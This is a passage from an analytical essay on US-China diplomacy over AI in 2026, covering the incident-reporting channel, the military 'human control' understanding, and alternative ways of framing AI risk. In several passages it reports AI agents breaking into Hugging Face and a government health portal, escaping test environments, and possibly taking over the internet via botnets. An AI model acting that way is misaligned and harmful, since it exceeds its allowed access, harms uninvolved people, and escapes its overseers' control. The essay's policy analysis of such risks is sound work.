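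Talks about AI in general had gone less well. The two governments held their first official dialogue in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN called it "in-depth, professional and constructive" in *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. No American official in Geneva was comparing AI models to nuclear weapons, so milder language did not secure an agreement either.

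Britain called the first AI summit, in 2023, a "safety" summit, but France chose a more positive name for its own meeting in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement there on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice-President J. D. Vance told delegates that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. The British government thought the statement did too little about national security, an objection that critics of weapon framing would not expect. The summit did produce some benefit-sharing, as governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million.

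In July 2025 the United States and China published rival AI plans within three days of each other. The Trump administration called its plan *Winning the Race*. On 26 July Li Qiang, China's premier, told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China's accompanying action plan offered developing countries help with infrastructure and skills.

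Here, race language accompanied an offer to share more, though it might be expected to reduce sharing. A country can compete for influence by giving technology away, as both superpowers did after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, similarly describes Beijing courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. This sharing goes to third countries and does nothing for safety between the rivals.

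People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* notes that the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI. They did so in 2024, and the Chinese resolution was about helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. It limited both to non-military uses. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against.

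At a summit in New Delhi that same month, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. The United States and China both signed, but the declaration is voluntary and doesn't commit any country to contribute a specific amount. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. India had organized the summit around access and development, and hardly anyone there was calling AI a weapon. The United States objected to international bodies having authority over AI, however people described the technology.

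### From accusations to talks in May 2026

The weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing were a bad time to start talking about AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. The State Department and the Treasury also sanctioned Chinese companies over their dealings with Iran.

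Trump went anyway, from 13 to 15 May. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he said "the guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said during the summit that Washington could hold such talks "because we are in the lead". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

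Two days later, Trump described the same conversation as one about a contest. He said Xi had told him that "the two countries are fighting for it" and that everyone else was far behind (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*). So neither the accusations of theft nor the language of a race stopped the two leaders from agreeing to talk, though that is about the least they could have announced.

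South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports one concern the two countries shared, that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI. Rivals can share a fear of weapons in other hands, as American and Soviet nuclear exporters did in the 1970s.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, wrote in May that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He said that in earlier exchanges American experts had wanted to discuss safety while their Chinese counterparts concentrated on export controls. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed a way round this problem in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution. They advised the governments to exchange technical practices instead of negotiating anything like an arms-control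 deal, and to leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. The September talks were much like what they had proposed.

### One agreement with two names

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, his Chinese counterpart in the trade talks, in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators did not discuss chip export controls. The next day Bessent told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals, and common threats", and that the new forum would be called the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue".

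Public warnings about AI peaked that week. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the risks, but the briefing did not commit any government to anything. Trump and Xi met at the White House the next day. Before the meeting, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Xi asked in his welcome speech that AI stay "under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

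*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts announcing the results. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The quoted sentences are otherwise nearly identical.

Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his own name for AI after complaining on social media that he disliked the word "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to use the term. Chinese officials did not use it in their own text, whether or not they had agreed to it.

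The disagreement over the name did not prevent the agreement, which is mild evidence that vocabulary matters less to negotiators than critics fear. But nothing in this agreement depends on a definition, whereas a treaty limiting "superintelligence" would depend entirely on how that word was defined. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a ban on artificial superintelligence, which in the administration's vocabulary could mean a ban on every chatbot. The new name makes it harder to discuss the most dangerous systems separately from the rest.

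It is unclear when the dialogue began. Both official texts call the November session the "next exchange", which implies an earlier one. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, counts the September meeting led by He and Bessent as the first and puts the next on 27 November. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports the American government's view that the November talks would be the first. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still said the next session was due that month.

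### What would count as an incident

The two governments announced the channel without defining its purpose. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* includes several specialists' suggestions for its use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings would expect reports of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks.

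Sisson's distinction between accidents and attacks affects how a channel frames AI. A channel for accidents treats AI as a hazard that can escape anyone's control, and each government would use it to report what its own developers had done. A channel for attacks treats AI as a weapon and would mostly carry accusations and denials. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American proposal covered incidents that count as national security threats, which could mean accidents or attacks.

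Chinese state media gave more detail. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* summarises a 2 October post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster. Citing a Chinese negotiator, the account reported that time had been very short in September and set out an agenda for November. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one. Setting consequences for failing to report would come closer to a binding rule than anything in the American statements.

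Triolo points out that neither government can report incidents it doesn't know about, so each would first need to make its own AI companies disclose serious ones. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for reporting. He also thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information shared through it. If a secret American model escaped from its test environment, a US official would have to decide whether to warn Beijing, which would reveal that the model existed. Someone who sees AI mainly as a weapon would be reluctant to give that warning, even if it could prevent a disaster.

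Trump and Kratsios soon stressed the limits of what they had agreed. Kratsios wrote that dialogue could not "drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". On 29 September Trump said he did not want to govern AI with Xi, because this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent sounded more cooperative on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping AI subject to human judgment. He also warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and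 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific countries.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", a narrower rule that leaves minor decisions to machines. Nobody in the administration had explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

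The understanding also does not appear in any written statement from the talks, VOA reported. China's foreign ministry wrote only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes almost the same words from Xinhua's account of what Xi told Trump. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

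The 2024 Lima agreement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding is much broader and much less well documented. Even on nuclear weapons, scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, consider a complete ban on AI in command systems unrealistic and want the two countries to agree on specific red lines. Meanwhile, the American military is moving towards more autonomy, and on 30 September Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

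Like the Lima statement, the Shenzhen understanding concerns AI in weapons and command systems, not general-purpose models. The leaders found this the easiest thing to agree on, since a president who agrees not to let a machine start a war gives up little that he wanted. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey suggests that the public also finds this the easiest thing to agree on.

In the same interview, Bessent spoke of Chinese AI as a rival's weapon. He called Chinese models "dangerous", blamed them for "any SI-based attack that you see", and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. His account leaves out the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He saw no conflict between the race and the understanding, calling them "two very different" matters, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

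Trump's statements were less consistent. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". In Washington on 20 November, he announced "joint guardrails" with China but told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". In September he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, so his support for guardrails was a change, though so far only in what he said.

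### What Beijing objects to

Chinese officials and state media dislike the idea that China is the threat, but they talk freely about AI as a threat. People's Daily wants the two countries to "move past zero-sum thinking and confrontation". Two days after Bessent's speech, China Daily told Washington in an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), not to politicise technology or turn it into a confrontation between blocs. Yet Yuyuan Tantian's agenda for the talks was largely about models that escape control, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China over whether governments could contain the technology.

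This is the pattern critics such as Werner would predict. Framing AI as a weapon in a rivalry annoys the Chinese government, which itself describes AI as a shared hazard. But the complaints are at least as much about policy as about words. China Daily's main charge is that the United States calls for cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China, and softer language would not address that.

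State media also have a reason to say these things, since a government that wants advanced chips gains by presenting export controls as an obstacle to safety. McGuire thinks Beijing's first priority is catching up with the United States. He may be right about the motive, but Chinese negotiators accepted an incident channel in September without getting any concession on chips. That counts somewhat against his prediction that they would discuss safety only as a way to get chips.

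Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" in late September and said that China wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI. Kratsios had just rejected any such role for the UN. Both governments accept that AI could endanger them, but they disagree about who else should help govern it.

### Why the two governments talked

The events of autumn 2026 are weak evidence that weapon language leads to cooperation, though its defenders could cite them. American officials compared AI to nuclear weapons, and within months the United States and China had an agreement that people compared to the Cold War hotline. But Ratcliffe spoke of "digital nuclear weapons" more than six weeks after Trump and Xi had agreed to talk, and earlier comparisons with the Manhattan Project had circulated for over a year without leading to any talks with Beijing. The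 nuclear analogy may have suggested the form of the agreement, since a hotline is a familiar thing to propose, but it probably did not motivate the two countries to reach one.

The behaviour of actual AI systems explains more. Tech Times calls Mythos the "immediate catalyst" for putting AI safety on the agenda in May, a month after Anthropic showed that the model could find serious flaws in every major operating system. The summer's incidents came too late to explain the dialogue, but they may help explain the reporting channel. After the attack on Hugging Face, Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Bessent proposed the alert system that September and told reporters that future talks could also cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

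This does not completely clear weapon language of influence, because people learned about Mythos partly through comparisons with weapons.

Trade helps explain why the talks were possible. Bessent and He are their countries' chief economic negotiators, and UDN reports that officials prepared the November session through existing channels for trade consultations. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi wanted to extend the truce in the trade war and prevent new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue requires little of either government and helps both present the relationship as stable. The dialogue also put finance and trade officials in charge of a subject that, under securitization theory, would be expected to fall to defence ministries.

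The schedule of meetings also mattered. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and officials expected a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Leaders like to announce something when they meet, which would explain why they announced a channel for incidents before deciding what counted as an incident, and why Bessent described an important military understanding that nobody had written down.

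These explanations are compatible. The truce and the run of summits gave the two governments occasions to agree on something, and Mythos and the runaway agents made AI an obvious subject. Weapon language seems to have been unnecessary for the talks, but it did not prevent them. The record cannot rule out a weaker form of the critics' argument, that the governments would have agreed on more if their officials had spoken differently. The closest comparison is the 2024 Geneva meeting, which came before the harshest language and achieved less.

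### Why there are no limits and no transfers

An incident report barely changes the balance of power. The government that sends it keeps its models, chips and laboratories, and may avoid a dangerous misunderstanding. Exchanging testing methods is a little riskier, since a good test for dangerous abilities can help a developer find them, but each side can choose what to show. A limit on development would require both governments to give up something valuable and to trust or inspect each other. McGuire thinks September's results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He believes the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up.

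Trump refuses limits on AI because he expects it to be worth trillions of dollars, wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, and objects to "globalist" rules in general. These reasons have little to do with AI being a weapon. His administration has also asked the G20, which includes many American allies, not to govern AI, and fear of a Chinese weapon would not explain that request. On this evidence, economic ambitions for AI did more to block limits in 2026 than the belief that it is a weapon. A president who thought AI was mainly a weapon, and one its owner might lose control of, would have had a stronger reason to bargain.

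Some of the missing steps would not require a joint treaty. Gilad Abiri, who coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice", suggests in Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could then impose those duties under its own laws. The duties would go further than Bessent's exchange of good practice because companies could not ignore them, but each country would still be free to develop whatever it wanted.

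Weapon framing is more clearly connected to the lack of benefit-sharing. Bessent defended the American lead as protection against dangerous Chinese models, and in the same interview promised tighter control of chips and remote access to them. The official texts mention "benefits" only as a topic for exchanging views. But fear of China does not fully explain the lack of sharing. Washington still licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own chips.

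The negotiators also seem to have made progress on safety by setting benefits aside. By McGuire's account, Chinese interest in export controls had held up the earlier talks, and in September the two sides left chips out of the discussion and reached an agreement. Someone who cares only about preventing accidents would call this a success, but a country hoping for access to advanced models took no part in the talks and got nothing from the agreement.

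The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that the lack of limits and the lack of shared benefits have the same cause. The nuclear powers offered to share technology in exchange for other countries' commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 2026 the United States did not ask China to give up any AI project, so it did not need to offer anything in return.

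## Other ways to describe the danger, and what each would cost

When a government wants more from its rival than an incident channel, how it describes AI affects what it thinks to ask for. Critics of weapon language have suggested several other descriptions, and the four in the table lead to different agreements.

| Description of AI | What governments would do | What becomes easier to agree | What gets lost |
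|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability that rivals share | Admit that either side could lose control, and slow down together | Incident warnings, talks on loss of control | Any reason to share benefits |
| A source of accidents | Test models before release, then report and investigate failures | Common standards and ways to check claims | Attention to deliberate attacks |
| An ordinary technology with a few weapon uses | Restrict those uses and trade freely in the rest | Narrow bans, wider access | A clear boundary, for general-purpose models |
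| Something to trade for restraint | Offer models and chips in return for safety commitments | Deals that cover both safety and benefits | Countries outside the deal |

### Shared vulnerability

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes both AI as a danger to everyone and China as a danger to democracies. He argues that companies must slow how fast they improve AI so that safety work can keep up. One reason is that AI has begun to help build its own successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The other is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Both dangers exist whoever builds the AI, and he acknowledges that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

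Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic has committed to this whether or not others follow. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist, writes in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that Amodei divides the third step into four levels. They range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, which Amodei calls "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

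Amodei also makes the rivalry with China part of his case for slowing down. He wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", because he thinks their developers can slow down only by as much as they are ahead before Chinese projects overtake them. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He reasons that Chinese developers might lose control of their AI or, if they didn't, could help China dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones.

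Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, replied in a letter to The Straits Times on 24 September 2026, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has labelled it "authoritarian" and "militarily existential". He accepts that Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but objects to leading with them when proposing a partnership. He would instead emphasise "mutually recognised vulnerability", as in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Rivals may find it easier to agree on the dangers they share than on what each could gain.

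Falcucci's prediction about China was too strong. His letter appeared on the day Xi met Trump at the White House, and the two governments then announced their dialogue. Amodei doesn't negotiate for the US government, so Beijing could treat his essay as one businessman's opinion.

Chinese state media did take offence. China Daily compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But it urged the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and described their planned dialogue as an opportunity. It again complained largely about policy, namely China's exclusion and American chip controls.

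Other critics dispute the threat itself. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks what a "lead" consists of, since one country could have the best model while the other had more robots, factories and energy. He also accuses Amodei of assuming that China could control AI that might escape American control. This accusation is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes begins with the risk that Chinese developers could lose control.

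*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs reply to an earlier Amodei essay, points out that a government can repress its own people without threatening other countries. The article then presents the United States as the real threat, which would be no better a way to open a negotiation.

Sinha offers a more useful test, based on a model of the AI race by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The outcome depends on the gap between two players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the player behind speeds up to catch up. According to The New Indian Express, the players can avoid this if the one behind comes to see catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not achieve this. Amodei spends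 three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. If the model is right, sharing the data would do more for a joint slowdown than the chip controls.

If governments describe AI as a shared vulnerability, the natural first result is talks about losing control of it. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to share their worries about losing control and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty.

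Limits would be much harder because they would be difficult to verify. Amodei cites the SALT arms agreements as a model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, but SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count. Sinha notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

Describing the danger as a shared vulnerability also offers little to countries that don't build advanced AI, because fear of an accident doesn't give anyone a reason to share useful models with them. Every measure Amodei proposes for slowing China would also slow India, as Sinha complains.

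### Accident prevention

Countries routinely cooperate on unintended dangers in aviation and medicine. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the UN's civil aviation agency. Under its rules, the purpose of a crash investigation is to prevent future crashes, not to assign blame. Drug regulators in many countries pool their reports of side effects.

Amodei has proposed something similar for AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 he based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft before they enter service. Independent experts would have to test the most capable models for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could block a model that failed, and developers would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days. The same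 essay still portrayed AI as a strategic weapon for states, so Amodei was using both comparisons.

These would be American rules. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* examines which technical work two hostile governments could do together. It weighs four areas against the worries that rivals might have about cooperating, such as leaked secrets and sabotage:

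- **Verification** means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Researchers can often develop these methods without improving any AI system. Inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, though, and a rival could hide a flaw in the checking system that let it fake compliance. Developing the system in public, with rewards for finding flaws, would reduce that danger.
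- **Protocols** are written procedures, including a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know. The main worry is that governments will bend the standards to suit their own companies.
- **Infrastructure** includes shared computing power and software. A partner could use it to build dangerous models as well as to study safety.
- **Evaluations** test what a model can do. A good test of whether a model can help build a nuclear or biological weapon may contain secret knowledge about the weapon.

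The paper describes verification and protocols as the less challenging areas for cooperation, but does not rule out the others. The agenda that Chinese state media described for the November talks is consistent with this, because it began with definitions and reporting rules. American and Chinese researchers have also cooperated more than their governments have. They work together more than researchers from any other two countries, both on AI safety and more broadly.

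Rivals can work together to prevent accidents even when the technology is a weapon. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did so because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how American bombs worked.

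The paper's ranking is less encouraging for benefit-sharing. Shared infrastructure could spread AI's benefits more widely, but it is one of the harder areas for cooperation because computing power is just as useful to a rival. A common definition of an incident is easy to share, partly because nobody can use it to build anything.

The comparison with aviation also has limits. Airlines lose customers when their planes crash, and a crash is hard to hide. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company, so the harm fell on people who had never chosen the product, and a developer might keep a less visible incident secret. Aviation became safer partly because investigators could study one crash after another. If the worst AI accident is as bad as Amodei fears, governments can't wait for it before writing the rules.

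Accident investigators look for mistakes, so their methods are poorly suited to cases where a government deliberately uses AI to attack a power grid. Rivals would need other rules for such attacks.

### Separating weapons from everything else

Governments could apply weapon rules to specific military uses and dangerous capabilities, and govern the rest of AI through ordinary trade and development policy. They already do some of this. Biden and Xi's agreement in Lima covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the UN limited its AI panel to non-military matters. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would be similarly narrow.

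Some people who distrust arms control for AI also have reasons to support separating rules for weapons from rules for AI as a whole. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It sees the contest as one between industries over computing power, factories, talent and energy. This argument weighs against a treaty on all AI, but much less against a rule about who may launch a missile.

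Narrow rules require less of each government, and negotiators can limit them to activities that inspectors can check. The 1963 test ban, for example, left out underground tests, which the superpowers could not detect from a distance. Treating civilian uses separately would also help benefit-sharing, because a school in Kenya could buy a tutoring model without the seller needing a licence designed for weapons.

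The boundary is unclear for general-purpose models. Only a set of filters separated Fable 5, an ordinary product, from Mythos 5, which is close to a cyberweapon. A jailbreak could cross that boundary, and Anthropic could move it by retraining a filter. Nuclear exporters could at least distinguish a power station from a uranium enrichment plant.

If regulators classified AI models as weapons based on capability, Mythos would count as one, and they would have to withhold it from foreign hospitals that wanted to find flaws in their own networks. If they classified models by use instead, the hospitals could have Mythos, but somebody would have to monitor what every customer did with it. Engineers and intruders both start by searching for flaws, and their requests may look the same until the intruder attacks. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can monitor how people use it.

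Sorting models by customer works no better, because an army and a bank may buy the same system. A rule about military uses would also not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A rule about dangerous capabilities would have helped only if it had applied during the test, before the agents had shown what they could do.

The line is easiest to enforce where AI meets something physical that people already control, such as a missile launcher or the synthetic DNA that companies sell. It can also be enforced for a model that the developer hosts, since the developer can choose which customers can use a capability. But a government that wanted to require this would need tests to decide which models the requirement covers, and it would have to repeat them whenever a developer improved its model.

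### Access in exchange for safety

In *Chips for Peace* (July 2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposes an explicit bargain modeled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. A country that agreed to regulate its own frontier AI would share in the benefits, and one that refused would have trouble getting the chips to build advanced AI.

Of the four descriptions, this is the only one that gives a government without advanced AI a direct reason to accept safety rules. It can also give a government worried about its rival's gains a reason to agree. In the invented licensing deal from earlier, a state that counted each of its rival's points as half a point lost valued the deal at −0.5 and refused it. That state would agree if the rival also accepted inspections worth more than 0.5 to it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a similar bargain, but it let exporters decide how much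 to share, so a new bargain would need to specify quantities, dates and who settles disputes.

Critics can object that O'Keefe's arrangement would divide the world into a club and everyone else. He expects "the United States and its democratic allies" to lead it, which means they would write the rules before other countries applied to join. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a harsher policy, a "strategy of control", which keeps the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule came close to this by dividing countries into three groups and placing almost no restrictions on close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). O'Keefe's plan differs from pure control because it promises to share the benefits, but a country outside the club would notice the difference only if it could join by following the rules.

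Clubs can also attract unexpected members. Pax Silica is an American-led group for securing the supply chain behind AI, and the Hudson Institute lists Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as the group's eighth and ninth members. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) presents it as a diplomatic success because Israel and Qatar, which have no formal relations, joined within 48 hours of each other. But Pax Silica hasn't tested whether countries will accept safety rules in return for chips, because its purpose is secure supply.

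China is the hardest country to fit into such an exchange. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not sign a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both sides. This is still an exchange, but it offers China relief from a threat instead of a gift, and Chinese officials might see little difference between his plan and the export controls they already resent.

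They might also doubt an American promise of access. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu wants the most advanced AI to reach everyone cheaply and openly, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He is only one researcher, but his complaint is about who gets the technology, so no longer calling AI a weapon would not satisfy him. Cheap Chinese models also weaken the club's bargaining position, because a country that can download one has less to lose by staying outside.

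### An alliance of middle powers

Verity Harding wants countries to have an alternative to joining an American or a Chinese camp. According to NDTV's summary of her WIRED interview, she proposes an alliance that would include Britain, Canada, France, India, Japan and South Korea. They would pool talent and money to develop another way of governing AI. She also argues that countries lose the ability to cooperate if they don't use it, which is a reason to start before the two leading powers are ready.

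The alliance would have little computing power. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to estimates in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Even if Harding's six countries had all the capacity outside the United States and China, they would have only about a tenth of the total, so they couldn't offer other countries a rival to the best American models any time soon.

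They would have other kinds of influence. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and all six countries have customers whom American and Chinese developers want. Together they could require every model to undergo the same safety tests before it is sold to those customers, and share the results with countries too poor to run such tests. Harding's proposal therefore looks more promising for common standards and modest benefit-sharing than for persuading Washington and Beijing to limit themselves. It could also become another exclusive group, since none of her six countries is in Africa or Latin America and Britain already belongs to Pax Silica.

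### The objection that milder language mobilizes no one

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, campaigners who stop invoking the China threat lose their most effective argument. Accident prevention in particular sounds like work for engineers, and legislators may see no reason to hurry.

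But American companies have used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, according to Transformer. None of these is an agreement with China, and lighter regulation makes one harder to carry out. Experiments on messaging also give no strong reason to expect hostile language to build support for cooperation.

Governments could drop the hostile framing and still warn of the danger, and even keep export controls. A warning that we could all lose control of AI is at least as alarming as a warning that China might win. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the controls but thinks "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to worse outcomes.

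Amodei's essay is a partial test, since it used both kinds of fear. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours, but Trump soon called fear of AI a "hoax". The New Indian Express points out that none of the three executives named a rate at which to slow down, so their endorsements didn't commit them to any specific slowdown. Even with the China threat included, the essay drew attention more easily than it got anyone to accept a limit.

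### The objection that governments will see through the words

If Washington renamed a chip ban a safety measure, Chinese officials would still not see it as one. Other ways to describe the danger are worth considering only because they involve different actions: opening a laboratory to evaluators, agreeing on what counts as an incident, or letting a country that keeps the rules buy a model.

What a government says still helps others interpret actions that could mean several things. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Chinese leaders will respond to how the United States frames its lead in AI as well as how it pursues it. If they believe Washington wants AI for economic growth, they have more room to take precautions of their own. If they think it wants to threaten the Communist Party's power at home, they may cut corners on safety or even consider war. American officials'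 statements can affect which motive Beijing believes, but only until their actions contradict those statements.

An action that requires sacrifice is more convincing than a speech. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that if Beijing is determined to race, the United States should resume research as slowly as it can without losing to China. He criticises Amodei's November 2026 follow-up for giving little space to international coordination. In the passage he quotes, Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

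A pause would be credible because it would use up some of the American lead, and Amodei opposes it for much the same reason. Washington could start with a smaller concession. It could tell Beijing how an American AI agent escaped from a test, in enough detail for Chinese developers to prevent the same failure, and see whether China sent a report in return.
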